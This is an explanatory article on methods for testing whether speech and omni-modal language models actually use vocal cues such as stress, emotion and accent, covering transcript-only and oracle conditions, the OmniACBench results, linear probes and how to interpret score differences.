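# Testing whether speech models use the audio: text-only and oracle input conditions

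## Words, voice and why a score does not show which was used

An audio language model takes sound as input and answers in text or speech. Researchers usually test one by asking it questions about recordings and counting the correct answers. When the recordings contain speech, the score doesn't show whether the model used the voice or only the words, because someone with only a transcript could answer many of the same questions. An experimenter can use controlled input decomposition to reduce this ambiguity, which means running the same task several times, with text in place of some or all of the other inputs, and comparing the scores.

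### What a voice adds to the words

The lexical content of an utterance is its words, as a transcript would record them. Acoustic cues are properties of the sound beyond the words, such as pitch, loudness, speed, stress or accent. Stress alone can change what a sentence means. *StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025), a benchmark of sentence stress, gives the example "I didn't say she stole the money". Stressing "I" implies that somebody else said it, stressing "didn't" makes the sentence a flat denial, and stressing "say" suggests that the speaker hinted at the theft without stating it. Stressing "she" implies that another person was the thief, "stole" that she may only have borrowed the money, "the" that it was some other money, and "money" that she took something else. VOA Learning English's *A Simple Sentence with Seven Meanings* gives one meaning for each word of a nearly identical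 sentence.

The transcript is the same seven words every time, but the sound of the stressed word differs. Speakers mark stress by pitch, loudness, duration and vowel quality.

Other cues apply to the whole utterance. A rising pitch can turn a statement into a question. *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli* (Major and Chatterjee, 2026) summarises earlier research showing that anger and happiness tend to raise the average pitch and quicken the speech, while sadness lowers the pitch and lengthens the sentence. Listeners also form impressions of a speaker's age, gender and character within about 400 milliseconds, according to *Behind a Voice There is a Speaker* (Pinheiro, 2025), a review of the psychology of voices. In this literature, "prosody" means the patterns of pitch, loudness and timing, and "paralinguistic" is a looser word for whatever a voice conveys apart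 from the words.

### How the models handle sound

Most audio language models have three parts, which *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes as a pipeline. An audio encoder turns the recording into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). A projector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors together with the written question and produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

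Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that measures the strength of the sound in 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. Its encoder then compresses the sequence sixteenfold, so each vector covers about 160 milliseconds and a two-second sentence reaches the language model as twelve or thirteen vectors. Those vectors can hold a trace of how the speaker sounded as well as the words, but the design does not guarantee that they do. Training may even make it less likely. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) notes that most audio language models use an encoder first trained to transcribe speech, typically OpenAI's Whisper, and transcription does not obviously require keeping the tone of voice. The later stage of training that connects sound to language also relies largely on transcription and on captions that describe recordings. How much information about the voice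 reaches the language model therefore has to be measured, and it can differ from model to model. Some models have no separate encoder. Gemma-4 12B, one of the two models whose internals Peng, Nuchged and Yao examine in *Beyond the Transcript* (2026), projects short stretches of the waveform directly into the language model.

A cascade is a simpler arrangement. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording, a language model answers from the transcript, and a speech synthesiser reads the answer out if the user expects a spoken reply. Only text passes between the components, so emotion, prosody and speaking rate cannot influence the language model, as *TASTE2* (2026) points out. This makes the cascade a useful comparison on tests of emotion or sarcasm, because its language model reaches its score without access to the voice.

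An omni-modal model takes text, images and sound together, and the ones discussed here also produce speech. Qwen3.5-Omni divides the work between a "Thinker", which receives the encoded sound and images and writes text, and a "Talker", which generates speech from the Thinker's text and internal representations. Other spoken models convert speech into discrete tokens and use one network for both speech and text tokens. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) stress in *OmniACBench* that spoken answers carry information in their delivery as well as in their words. A model could interpret its input correctly and determine the right tone for its reply, but still fail to produce that tone.

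### A right answer without the voice

Peng, Nuchged and Yao illustrate the problem with the sentence "I am so happy". Suppose a test includes a recording of it by a speaker who sounds delighted, and the model must choose between happy, sad, angry and neutral. One model might pick "happy" because of the pitch and energy of the voice, and another because the sentence contains the word "happy". A cascade would also pick "happy", so all three would receive the same score for this item.

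Only a recording in which the voice contradicts the words, such as a sarcastic or tearful "I am so happy", would separate a model that uses the words from one that uses the voice. In a test of 100 recordings where the words point to the correct emotion 70 times and to a wrong one 30 times, a model that reads the words well and ignores the voice would score 70%. A model that relies on the voice but misjudges it in 30 recordings would also score 70%. Billa (2026) makes the same point about whole systems in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*. Two systems can reach the same accuracy through different decisions on individual items, so Billa compares their answers one by one.

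Beating chance is not enough either. Chance is the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and 16.7% with six. A model can exceed it by reading the transcript, and sometimes even without the transcript, because the question and options may make one answer more plausible than the others. A model's text prior is the accuracy it reaches from the question, the options and general knowledge alone.

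Billa also offers a definition of how much there is to gain from the sound. Let A be the audio, T its transcript and Y the correct answer. The mutual information I(A; Y) is the number of bits by which knowledge of the audio reduces the uncertainty about the answer, and I(T; Y) is the same quantity for the transcript. The "acoustic surplus" of a task is the difference:

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

Billa calls a task text-sufficient if the surplus is close to zero, as with factual questions and topic classification, and text-insufficient if the answer depends on prosody that the transcript leaves out. The sentence about the stolen money is an example of the second kind. If its two possible meanings occur equally often in the test and the speaker stresses the words clearly, the recording removes all the uncertainty about which meaning is intended and the transcript removes none, so the surplus is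 one bit.

Billa places emotion recognition among the text-insufficient tasks. That is a fair description of the task, but the words of an item such as "I am so happy" are often enough to identify the emotion. A task's name is therefore not enough to tell how many of its items require the voice, and an emotion benchmark may contain many that do not.

This matters wherever people rely on a model to respond to a voice. Google's *Advanced audio dialog and generation with Gemini 2.5* advertises a voice assistant that responds to the user's tone, because the same words spoken differently can lead to very different conversations. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* lists the feature for developers building their own assistants. Such a feature doesn't help a user who says "I'm fine" in a breaking voice if the reply depends only on the words. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*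 (2026) describes how researchers also use audio-capable models as automatic judges of speech quality, prosody and speaking style. In *SpeechEditBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that edit recordings, the model that judges emotion is instructed to go by "audio delivery only" but also receives a transcript. If it relied on the transcript, an edit that left the voice unchanged could pass when the words suited the intended emotion.

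### Present, encoded, used

"Does the model use the voice?" combines three questions that need different evidence. Is the information in the recording? Is it in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the input? Does it change the answer?

Whether the information is **present** in the recording does not depend on the model. Experimenters can check by measuring the sound or by testing whether human listeners can tell the difference. The clearest test uses matched-content speech, in which the same words are spoken in different ways, so that only the voice can give the answer. RAVDESS, a widely used collection, has 24 actors say "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door" in eight emotional tones. Major and Chatterjee measured all 1,440 of its spoken recordings and found that pitch, loudness and duration each varied with the emotion, but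 no single measurement separated every pair of emotions. At normal intensity, for example, the female actors' average pitch did not differ reliably between happy and angry sentences, so telling those two apart would require other cues. Because the words don't indicate the emotion, a system with only the transcript could do no better than always naming one of the more common emotions, which would be right for 192 of the 1,440 recordings, or 13.3%.

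To find out whether the information is **encoded** in the activations, researchers commonly train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input and predicts some property of the recording. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes it as

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the vector of activations at one layer, W and b are numbers that the probe learns, and g turns the result into a prediction such as "angry" or "neutral". The experimenter collects activations for recordings with known labels, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. High accuracy means that a simple calculation can recover the property from that layer. Low accuracy is harder to read, because the property may be missing or may be there in a form too complicated for the probe.

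A probe's accuracy also needs a baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, reports that probes recover a significant amount of information even from networks with random weights, so good accuracy may have little to do with what the model learned. More flexible classifiers can also memorise patterns in their own training data, in which case their accuracy reflects the probe more than the model. This is a major reason for using linear probes.

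*Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) distinguishes three ways a model can get prosody wrong. The encoder and projector may lose the cue before it reaches the language model. The language model may receive the cue but represent it as the wrong category, for instance a question as a statement. Or it may represent the right category but give an answer that does not reflect it. All three failures end in the same wrong answer, so experimenters have to look inside the model to tell them apart.

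A successful probe does not establish that the model **used** the voice, because activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step draws on. Belinkov attributes this problem to the probing procedure, in which the experimenter trains the probe separately from the model and the model's own task plays no part in the probe's score. Saying that a model used the voice means that the same words in a different voice would have changed its answer, or at least made that answer less likely. Testing this requires changing the input or the activations and observing the output. A model can use the voice and still be wrong, for example by answering "happy" in response to an angry voice. But it cannot use a cue that is missing from the recording or lost during processing.

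### Scores to compare against

Controlled input decomposition changes the input to test whether a model uses the audio. It depends on reference conditions, which are versions of the task that provide scores for comparison. In the all-to-text condition, the experimenter replaces every non-text input with text. The model must still infer the target value, the specific property that determines the correct answer ("angry", "fast", "the fourth word is stressed"). When speech is the only non-text input, the model receives only the words, and this is usually called the transcript-only condition.

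The oracle condition also states the target value in the text. "Oracle" refers to supplying this value, not to a perfect system, and the score can fall well below 100%. For example, a model may be told that the stress is on "she" and still fail to conclude that somebody else stole the money.

Neither the text-only condition nor the oracle condition includes audio. If a model does much better in the oracle condition than with the transcript alone, this shows that the stated value helps it, but the text model inside a cascade could improve just as much. To learn anything about the model's use of the voice, the experimenter has to compare both scores with the model's score when it receives the recording.

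## The original experiment: one task in five versions

The name "controlled input decomposition" comes from OmniACBench, a benchmark that Kim and colleagues published in March 2026 to test how omni-modal models speak. A model receives a short written script, a spoken instruction and an image, and must read the script aloud. The instruction names one feature of the voice, and the image implies how that feature should sound. For example, if the instruction names phonation (how the vocal folds produce sound) and the image shows people studying in a library, the model should whisper.

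The spoken instruction names the feature in words, so a transcript contains everything the model needs, whatever the tone of the recording. OmniACBench therefore measures control over the output voice. Its results don't show whether a model notices how a user sounds, though the same method can also be used to test that.

### The items

Each of the 3,559 items has one feature and one target value.

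| Feature | Target values (number of items) | Typical image |
|---|---|---|
| Speech rate | fast (298), slow (298) | a pot boiling over; an elderly person |
| Phonation | whisper (590) | people studying in a library reading room |
| Pronunciation | the right reading of a heteronym (631) | a scene that fits one meaning of the word |
| Emotion | anger (100), disgust (98), fear (100), joy (99), sadness (100), surprise (100) | a person with an angry expression |
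| Global accent | Australia (200), India (198), UK (151) | the Sydney Opera House |
| Timbre | adult female (147), adult male (150), elderly female (150), elderly male (149) | an elderly woman |

A heteronym is a word with one spelling and more than one pronunciation, such as "bass", which can be a fish or an instrument. Timbre here means the apparent age and sex of the speaker.

The answer depends on both the image and the instruction. If the instruction concerns speech rate, a picture of an elderly woman means "slow", because Kim and colleagues drew on studies that recommend slower speech for older listeners. If the instruction concerns timbre, the same picture means that the model should sound like an elderly woman. Some of these pairings are conventions, and many people would read to an elderly woman at their normal speed.

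Generative models produced the images, scripts and recorded instructions. Human annotators wrote image keywords for each target value, such as "a boiling-over pot". A language model expanded each keyword into a prompt of five to eight visual elements, and an image generator made an image from each prompt. Language models also wrote the scripts, which average 37 characters, and paraphrased a template instruction for each feature. Text-to-speech systems turned the paraphrases into recordings. To keep any one model's patterns from dominating, the pipeline picked a model at random from a pool at every step. The text pool was Gemini 3 Flash, GPT 5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5.

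A script can spoil an item by giving away the answer. "Hurry, the kitchen is on fire" would suggest fast speech even without the image. Kim and colleagues asked for scripts that were neutral about emotion, nationality, gender and age. They then used Grok 4 Fast, a model from outside the pools, to filter out items whose target a reader could "fully" infer from the script alone, and human reviewers repeated the check. Two other filters removed paraphrases that changed the instruction's meaning and images that no longer matched their keyword. Of 3,640 items, 3,586 passed the automatic filters and 3,559 also passed the human review.

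The word "fully" is too weak, because a script that makes one emotion likelier than the others would still pass. Running the models on the scripts alone and scoring the emotion of their output would show how much the scripts give away, but OmniACBench reports only reading errors for its script-only run. Hints in the scripts can't have helped the models much, because the scores were so low.

### Scoring the speech

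A model first has to read the right words. Kim and colleagues transcribe its speech with OpenAI's Whisper and calculate the word error rate:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the script

The measure for speech rate is ΔWPM, the average words per minute on the "fast" items minus the average on the "slow" items. The subtraction removes each model's usual speed, so a model that speaks equally fast on all items scores zero.

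Whispering can also be measured directly. The vocal folds barely vibrate in a whisper, so it has little or no fundamental frequency, the vibration rate that listeners hear as pitch. An utterance counts as whispered if software detects a fundamental frequency in fewer than 30% of its short time slices. In Expresso, a collection of expressive recordings, 90.8% of the whispers and 0.2% of the normal utterances met this criterion. Since all 590 phonation items call for a whisper, a model that whispered everything would score very well without using the images.

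Pronunciation has its own error rate, which compares the speech sounds (phonemes) the model produced with a reference sequence based on Wiktionary. Lower is better, as with WER.

No single measurement captures emotion, accent or timbre, so Kim and colleagues trained a classifier for each on 11,000 to 12,000 recordings. On recordings held back from training, the classifiers were right 89.43% of the time for emotion, 97.29% for accent and 96.67% for timbre. The accent classifier's only labels are Australian, Indian and British, so it would give one of these labels even to a reply in American English.

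### The library item, five times

In this example, the keyword is "people studying in a library reading room", the target value is "whisper", and the script is "The new timetable starts on Monday". The table shows what the model receives in each version. The keyword comes from the benchmark, but the script and the instructions are made up for illustration.

| Version | Instruction | Scene | Script |
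|---|---|---|---|
| Original | a recording: "Choose the phonation that suits the scene" | an image of the reading room | written |
| S-to-T (speech to text) | the same sentence in writing | an image of the reading room | written |
| I-to-T (image to text) | the recording | the words "people studying in a library reading room" | written |
| All-to-T | the sentence in writing | the words "people studying in a library reading room" | written |
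| Oracle | in writing: "Read the script in a whisper" | no longer needed | written |

In all five versions, the model answers in speech and the correct answer is the same whispered sentence. In the Original version, the model has to understand the recording, recognise the library, conclude that whispering is appropriate and then whisper. S-to-T removes the need to understand speech, and I-to-T removes the need to interpret an image. In All-to-T (all-to-text), the model still has to infer from "library" that it should whisper. In Oracle, it only has to whisper. A gain from one version to another therefore suggests which step was causing trouble.

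The substitutions are easy because the material is synthetic. Every recording began as a written sentence and every image as a keyword, so Kim and colleagues could give the model that text in place of the sound or picture. They also knew the target value because they had chosen it before generating the item. With natural recordings and photographs, people would have to transcribe the speech, describe the pictures and agree on what they imply, and any mistakes would look like differences between conditions.

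The written instruction replaces the recording exactly, but the keyword only approximates the image because it leaves out several of the image's elements. I-to-T therefore simplifies the scene as well as putting it into words.

For some features, the keyword contains the answer. "A person with an angry expression" names the emotion, "the national flag of India" names the country, and "an elderly woman" names the voice. But "a boiling-over pot" doesn't mention speed. All-to-T therefore tests inference for speech rate and whispering, whereas for emotion it is close to Oracle.

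### Results on the original task

Kim and colleagues tested eight open models. In the reference row, the first four scores come from five human readers, and the last three (emotion, accent and timbre) are the classifiers' accuracy on held-out recordings.

| Model | WER (lower is better) | ΔWPM | Phoneme errors (lower is better) | Whispered (%) | Emotion (%) | Accent (%) | Timbre (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
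| Reference | 0.05 | 65.9 | 1.2 | 96.8 | 89.43 | 97.3 | 96.67 |
| Chance | – | – | – | – | 16.7 | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 1.04 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 21.44 | 39.3 | 24.66 |
| InteractiveOmni 8B | 1.23 | −0.7 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 14.57 | 33.7 | 24.33 |
| InteractiveOmni 4B | 1.31 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 15.81 | 33.3 | 24.83 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 2.14 | −1.8 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 17.09 | 31.3 | 25.17 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 4.15 | 0.8 | 10.3 | 0.8 | 19.10 | 29.0 | 24.66 |
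| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 4.51 | 0.9 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 16.58 | 28.7 | 24.66 |
| Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni | 5.21 | −2.8 | 9.3 | 1.7 | 16.75 | 36.2 | 25.17 |
| MGM-Omni 7B | 5.96 | −0.6 | 22.0 | 0.0 | 16.42 | 36.6 | 25.34 |

The models barely adapted their voices. Human readers spoke about 66 words per minute faster on the "fast" items than on the "slow" ones. The difference was six words per minute for MiniCPM-o and less than one for every other model, and four models spoke slightly slower on the "fast" items. No model whispered more than ten of the 590 phonation items.

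On emotion, four of the eight models scored above the 16.7% expected by chance, one of them by 0.05 percentage points. Random guessing on 597 items will often score up to three points above or below that, so only MiniCPM-o, at 21.44%, scored clearly above chance.

For accent, the 33.3% baseline is slightly low because the three countries are not equally common in the benchmark. A model that always sounded Australian to the classifier would score 36.4%, and only MiniCPM-o beat that by more than one item.

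The timbre scores look like those of models that never change their voice. A model that always sounded like an adult woman would be right on 147 of the 596 items, or 24.66%, and three models scored exactly that. One that always sounded like an adult man, or like an elderly woman, would get 25.17%, the score of two others. Scores this close to chance could match by accident, but the design of some of these systems also suggests a fixed voice.

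Many models also failed to follow the script. If the word error rates are ratios, which would fit the human readers' 0.05, a rate above 1 means that the model made more errors than there are words in the script. This can happen only if the model adds words of its own, for example by commenting on the picture.

These models date from 2025 and early 2026. Qwen3-Omni has since had at least two successors, Qwen3.5-Omni in April 2026 and *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) in September, which the results don't cover.

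### Checking the separate skills

A poor score could simply mean that a model can't read aloud, can't follow a spoken instruction or can't interpret the images, so Kim and colleagues tested each skill separately.

All eight models read the script well when given nothing else, with word error rates between 0.09 and 0.14. Adding a spoken instruction made almost no difference (0.09 to 0.15). The extra words in the Original version therefore seem to come from the image, or from having to combine it with the instruction. To test the images, the experimenters had the models answer a multiple-choice question in writing about whether fast or slow speech suited the picture. The models chose correctly 92.11% to 97.50% of the time. Qwen3-Omni scored highest, although its own speech was no faster on the urgent items than on the others.

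Kim and colleagues conclude that the difficulty probably lies in combining the skills, but the checks leave room for other explanations. The multiple-choice question lists the possible values, so a model that picks "fast" from two options has not shown that it would connect a boiling pot with speed unprompted. Also, only the Oracle version, not the three checks, tests whether a model can whisper, hurry or put on an accent when plainly asked to.

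### Three ways to fail

Scores generally rise from Original towards Oracle, but the size of the increase varies widely with the model and the feature. Kim and colleagues distinguish three patterns.

**The model can't produce the sound.** On timbre, every model stays near chance in all five versions. Even a written request for an elderly man's voice has no visible effect. Most models also stay near chance on accent and whispering, with MiniCPM-o as the main exception. These flat scores don't show whether the earlier steps worked, because a model that worked out from the picture that it should sound like an elderly man would score the same as one that didn't.

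The models' design partly explains the failure on timbre. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a last stage of training that fits the speech generator to specific voices. According to *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2026), MiniCPM-o takes its voice from a reference recording in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model. A developer who wants an elderly man's voice from that model can supply a recording of one, but a request in the user's turn may have little chance of overriding the reference recording.

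**The model can produce the sound but doesn't infer that it should.** Qwen3-Omni and both sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni change their speed substantially under Oracle, so they can speak faster and slower when explicitly asked. In the other four versions their speed barely changes, even in All-to-T, which puts the scene into words. MiniCPM-o shows the same pattern for whispering and accent. The accent result is surprising because keywords such as "the national flag of India" name the country. The model seems to need the request itself ("speak with an Indian accent").

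Kim and colleagues call this pattern a "failure of implicit acoustic inference", but that name may be too strong. The multiple-choice results show that the Qwen models can connect a picture with a speed. They may draw the same conclusion while reading the script and then fail to act on it. Low scores in All-to-T followed by a jump under Oracle are consistent with either a failure to make the inference or a failure to act on it.

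**The model can infer the value from text, but does so less well when the information arrives in several forms.** MiniCPM-o does fairly well on speech rate in All-to-T, so it can go from a written description of an urgent scene to faster speech. It does worse in S-to-T, where the scene is still an image, and in I-to-T, where the instruction is still a recording. Neither input is a serious obstacle by itself. MiniCPM-o reads the script as accurately with a spoken instruction as without one, and it picks the right value from the image 94.75% of the time. The complexity of the images can't be the whole explanation, because performance also drops in I-to-T, which has no image. This is the best evidence in the experiment for a problem with combining inputs, but it comes from one model and one feature.

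Emotion scores follow a different pattern, improving steadily from Original to Oracle. Kim and colleagues report that most models stay above chance throughout, but only four of the eight do so in the Original version. They take the steady rise as a sign that models recover emotional cues from context more easily than other cues. The keywords could explain part of the rise more simply, since replacing the picture of an angry person with the words "a person with an angry expression" gives the model the answer.

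### Do the classifiers hear what people hear?

The emotion classifier was trained largely on acted recordings, including RAVDESS, and might misjudge synthetic voices. Kim and colleagues therefore took 130 items (60 for emotion, 30 for accent and 40 for timbre) and had MiniCPM-o and Qwen3-Omni speak each one in the Original and Oracle versions. They had five people label each of the 520 resulting clips, then compared the majority label with the target value. The accuracies were close to those measured with the classifiers for both models and in both versions.

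The finding that MiniCPM-o can produce an accent on request but can't change its voice therefore doesn't seem to depend on a quirk of the classifiers. However, the samples are small, and people and classifiers may have disagreed about individual clips even though their overall accuracy was similar.

### Where the information stops

The five versions test only how the model's output changes with its input. To see how far through the model's layers the target value can still be detected, Kim and colleagues trained linear probes on MiniCPM-o, their best performer, and on Qwen3-Omni, which does well on tests with written answers. They trained separate probes for emotion, accent and timbre at each layer. They scored the probes by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each value so that common values don't count for more.

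In MiniCPM-o, the linear probes could recover the intended value, such as the one indicated by the angry face or the Indian flag, throughout the language model and into the part that generates speech. In Qwen3-Omni, which has the same two parts as Qwen3.5-Omni, the probes succeeded in the Thinker but did no better than chance in the Talker, which generates the speech.

The designs of the two systems may explain this. MiniCPM-o's speech generator receives the language model's internal activations for every word it is about to say, and Cui and colleagues intend these activations to carry decisions about prosody. Qwen3-Omni's Talker receives audio and image features and the text of the conversation and reply, but it no longer receives the Thinker's internal representations of text. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* justifies the change by saying that text tokens already contain essentially the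 same information.

That may be true for an ordinary reply, but in this task the reply is a neutral script, and its words don't show that the Thinker has chosen "fast". The Talker would have to infer the speed again from the boiling pot. Under Oracle, the request to speak fast is part of the conversation, so the Talker can read it directly. This would explain why Qwen3-Omni's speech rate improves only under Oracle.

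The older Qwen model counts against this explanation. According to the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), its Talker receives the Thinker's internal representations, yet both versions of the model show the same pattern on speech rate and do no better on the original task. A direct connection is evidently not enough. MiniCPM-o's results support the same conclusion. Timbre was one of the three features in the probe experiment, and the model's timbre score stayed at chance, so information that reaches the speech generator does not necessarily affect the voice. Because the comparison covers only two models, which differ in many ways, Kim and colleagues suggest only that closer integration may be an advantage.

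Another remedy is to have the model write down what it infers. *EmoOmni* (2026), a separate project on emotional dialogue, has the model reason explicitly about the user's emotion and pass the result to its Talker as an instruction, in effect writing its own oracle condition. This is meant to preserve the emotional detail in the speech. On the project's own benchmark, a system with 7 billion parameters performed about as well as models of around 30 billion that used the same Talker. One would expect this if inferred values tend to get lost before they reach the speech, although the comparison covers emotion only and did not use the OmniACBench items.

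## What each difference between conditions measures

A difference between two scores is informative only if the experimenter knows everything that changed between the conditions. In controlled input decomposition, what changed depends on where the acoustic cue is. In a speaking task such as OmniACBench, the model has to produce the cue in its own voice. In a listening task, the cue is in the recording, and the model has to take it into account, often in a written answer. Both kinds of task have an all-to-text and an oracle condition, but score differences don't mean the same thing in each.

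### Speaking tasks

The first comparison is between Oracle and chance. The Oracle input explicitly requests a whisper or an Indian accent, so a score well above chance shows that the model can produce the requested speech. For whispering, the rate at which the model whispers when just reading the script is a better baseline than chance.

**Oracle minus All-to-T** measures what the model loses when it has to infer the value from a description. Both conditions are entirely in writing, so the difference doesn't depend on hearing or vision. Differences in wording can still widen the gap. One of the oracle prompts that Kim and colleagues use asks for the script "as fast as possible", which is faster than a picture of a boiling pot suggests, so a model that inferred "fast" every time might still speak faster under Oracle.

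**All-to-T minus Original** measures how much worse the model performs when it receives the instruction as audio and the scene as an image, rather than both as text. The drop can come from misrecognizing the instruction, misinterpreting the image or failing to combine the two. It can also come from the image being more complicated than the keyword that replaces it.

The two differences add up to the gap between Original and Oracle. Suppose a model scores 35 under Original, 50 under All-to-T and 80 under Oracle, with chance at 25. Of the 45-point gap, 30 points correspond to inferring the value and 15 to the form of the inputs. If the model scored only 30 under Oracle, it would be just 5 points above chance, leaving almost no room for either difference. OmniACBench's flat timbre scores have this problem.

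### Listening tasks

Suppose that a speaker says "I didn't say she stole the money" with the stress on "she", and the model has to choose what the speaker implies. Three conditions matter:

- **T** (transcript only): the model reads the seven words.
- **A** (audio): the model hears the recording.
- **O** (oracle): the model reads the words and a note that the stress is on "she".

**A minus T** measures the net benefit of the recording over the words alone. Of the three differences, only this one can be evidence that the model used the voice.

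**O minus A** measures how much the score drops when the model has to hear the value instead of being told it. The drop includes every failure between the sound and the answer, even a failure to act on a cue that the model has recognised. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) gives an example of this from VoxParity, a test of voice agents that handle phone calls. A caller agrees to have the electricity disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. When asked what they could hear, all four leading systems identified the monitor, yet three scheduled the disconnection and none applied the hold that the rules require.

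A small O minus A is a good result only if both scores are high. *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* (2026) replaced the sounds that told a model about a social situation with written descriptions. No model did meaningfully worse with the text and some did better, but their failures persisted. The paper concludes that hearing was not the bottleneck. It also treats the text score as an upper bound on what perfect hearing could contribute, because a description may organise the information better than the raw sound does.

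**O minus T** compares two conditions without audio and measures how much being told the value helps the model. A large difference means that the task depends on the value and that the model can reason with it when it is given in writing.

### Two models with the same text scores

The following scores are invented.

| | T | A | O | A − T | O − A | O − T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 85 | 90 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
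| Model 2 | 40 | 41 | 90 | 1 | 49 | 50 |

T and O alone cannot show whether a model uses audio, because any value of A is compatible with T = 40 and O = 90. Both models gain 50 points from the stated value, but Model 1 gains 90% as much from the recording and Model 2 gains only 2% as much. This percentage, called recovery, is (A − T) / (O − T).

Results from real systems come close to both parts of this argument. On VoxParity's emotional calls whose scenario did not state the relevant rule, a text-only model given a description of the caller's delivery scored 0.76 out of 1, while no audio system without such a description scored above 0.57. So a model can score high without hearing the call if the value is written out. DeSTA2.5-Audio resembles Model 2. When Peng and Nuchged asked it whether recordings were questions or statements, it answered "statement" every time unless the cue was written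 out.

Model 2 could get the invented score of 41 whether it ignores the voice or uses it constantly. It might answer the same 40 items correctly as before and one more, or it might gain 20 items by using the voice and lose 19 by misjudging the speaker. *OmniGUI* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate smartphones, shows effects in both directions. Removing sound and video lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 10.5 points on tasks that depend on them, while adding them lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 49.9% to 40.8%. Such gains and losses can average close to zero, which is another reason to compare answers item by item.

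### When more than the voice changes

A minus T compares speech with writing, so it also reflects how well the model handles each form. If the model reasons better about text or misrecognizes a few spoken words, A falls for reasons unrelated to tone. If the transcript contains errors or leaves out background noise and changes of speaker, T falls instead.

In *GlobeAudio* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, Qwen3-Omni-Flash scored on average 8.69 points lower with transcripts than with recordings. The paper attributes this difference to prosody and other properties of the voice. That is plausible for natural speech, but the transcripts may also have lost information in other ways. The benchmark's third condition, with neither audio nor transcript, measures the text prior. It can't separate these two explanations because it removes the words as well.

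Peng and colleagues use two comparisons that keep the form more nearly constant. In one, they subtract the score on synthetic readings of the transcript from the score on the original recordings. Both inputs are speech with essentially the same words, but the synthetic voice may help or mislead the model. In the other, they give the model the transcript in both conditions and add the recording in one, but the result then depends on how well the model combines text with sound. Models can combine them poorly. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) reports that several models often did worse on emotionally neutral sentences with text and audio together than with audio alone.

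Each comparison has a weakness that doesn't affect the other, so a pattern that appears in both is more convincing. The table shows the average gains, in percentage points, for 19 open models and for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Type of task | Comparison | Open models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recording as a whole (speaker, emotion, scene) | recording minus synthetic reading | 9.8 | 27.7 |
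| | transcript and recording minus transcript | 8.0 | 23.8 |
| Patterns within the recording (stress, intonation) | recording minus synthetic reading | 3.1 | 26.4 |
| | transcript and recording minus transcript | 2.7 | 22.6 |

On tasks where the words usually determine the answer, the gains were between −0.3 and 1.2 points, as expected if the comparisons work. The two measures do not always agree for a single model. On the first type of task, Gemma-4 12B gained 5.2 points when the recording accompanied the transcript but lost 0.4 against the synthetic readings. One would conclude from the first figure alone that the model makes some use of the sound, and from the second that it makes none.

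Mangla instead subtracts the change that a cascade shows on the same items:

(A − T for the system) − (A − T for the cascade)

The cascade's language model receives only a transcript of the call, so the change in its score after the switch to audio measures only the effect of transcription. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system rises from 50 to 53 with audio while the cascade falls from 50 to 44 because its recogniser gets some digits wrong. The system's advantage is then nine points, its own gain of three plus the cascade's loss of six. This assumes that the switch to audio would have lowered both scores equally if neither had used the voice. A system that recognises words better than the cascade could be credited with using the voice even if it didn't. Of the 23 systems to which this test could be applied, 11 passed, and all 11 still passed without the items in which noise masks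 a word.

### Why OmniACBench is not a listening test

OmniACBench has two conditions that resemble A and T. The model hears the instruction in Original and reads it in S-to-T, with the same image in both. However, the benchmark's acoustic demands are on the output, and the correct answer doesn't depend on the instruction's tone. Any difference between the two conditions therefore measures how well the model understands spoken words, or how well it handles them alongside an image.

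A cascade could in principle get every item right. A speech recogniser would transcribe the instruction, a model that takes text and images would choose "whisper", and an expressive speech synthesiser would whisper the script.

The library item would test listening only if the user's voice conveyed the target value. For example, the user might say "Please read this to me" once in a whisper and once at normal volume, and the model would have to match the delivery. The transcript would be the same both times, so only a model that used the sound could do better than a fixed guess. The model would still have to produce a whisper, which a written question about how the user spoke would not require.

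### Four versions as a two-by-two design

Every version of an OmniACBench item except Oracle gives the instruction as speech or text and the scene as an image or keywords.

| | Scene as image | Scene as keywords |
|---|---|---|
| **Spoken instruction** | Original | I-to-T |
| **Written instruction** | S-to-T | All-to-T |

With a written instruction, the cost of using an image instead of keywords is All-to-T − S-to-T. With a spoken instruction, the same cost is I-to-T − Original. If the form of the instruction makes no difference to the cost of the image, the two are equal. The interaction term is the amount by which they differ:

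(All-to-T − S-to-T) − (I-to-T − Original) = Original − S-to-T − I-to-T + All-to-T

A negative result means the image lowers the score more when the instruction is spoken, and a positive result means it lowers the score less. The invented scores below show how much this can matter.

| Invented case | Original | S-to-T | I-to-T | All-to-T | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate costs | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 0 |
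| Extra cost together | 40 | 70 | 75 | 80 | −25 |
| Either one is enough | 40 | 45 | 45 | 80 | +30 |
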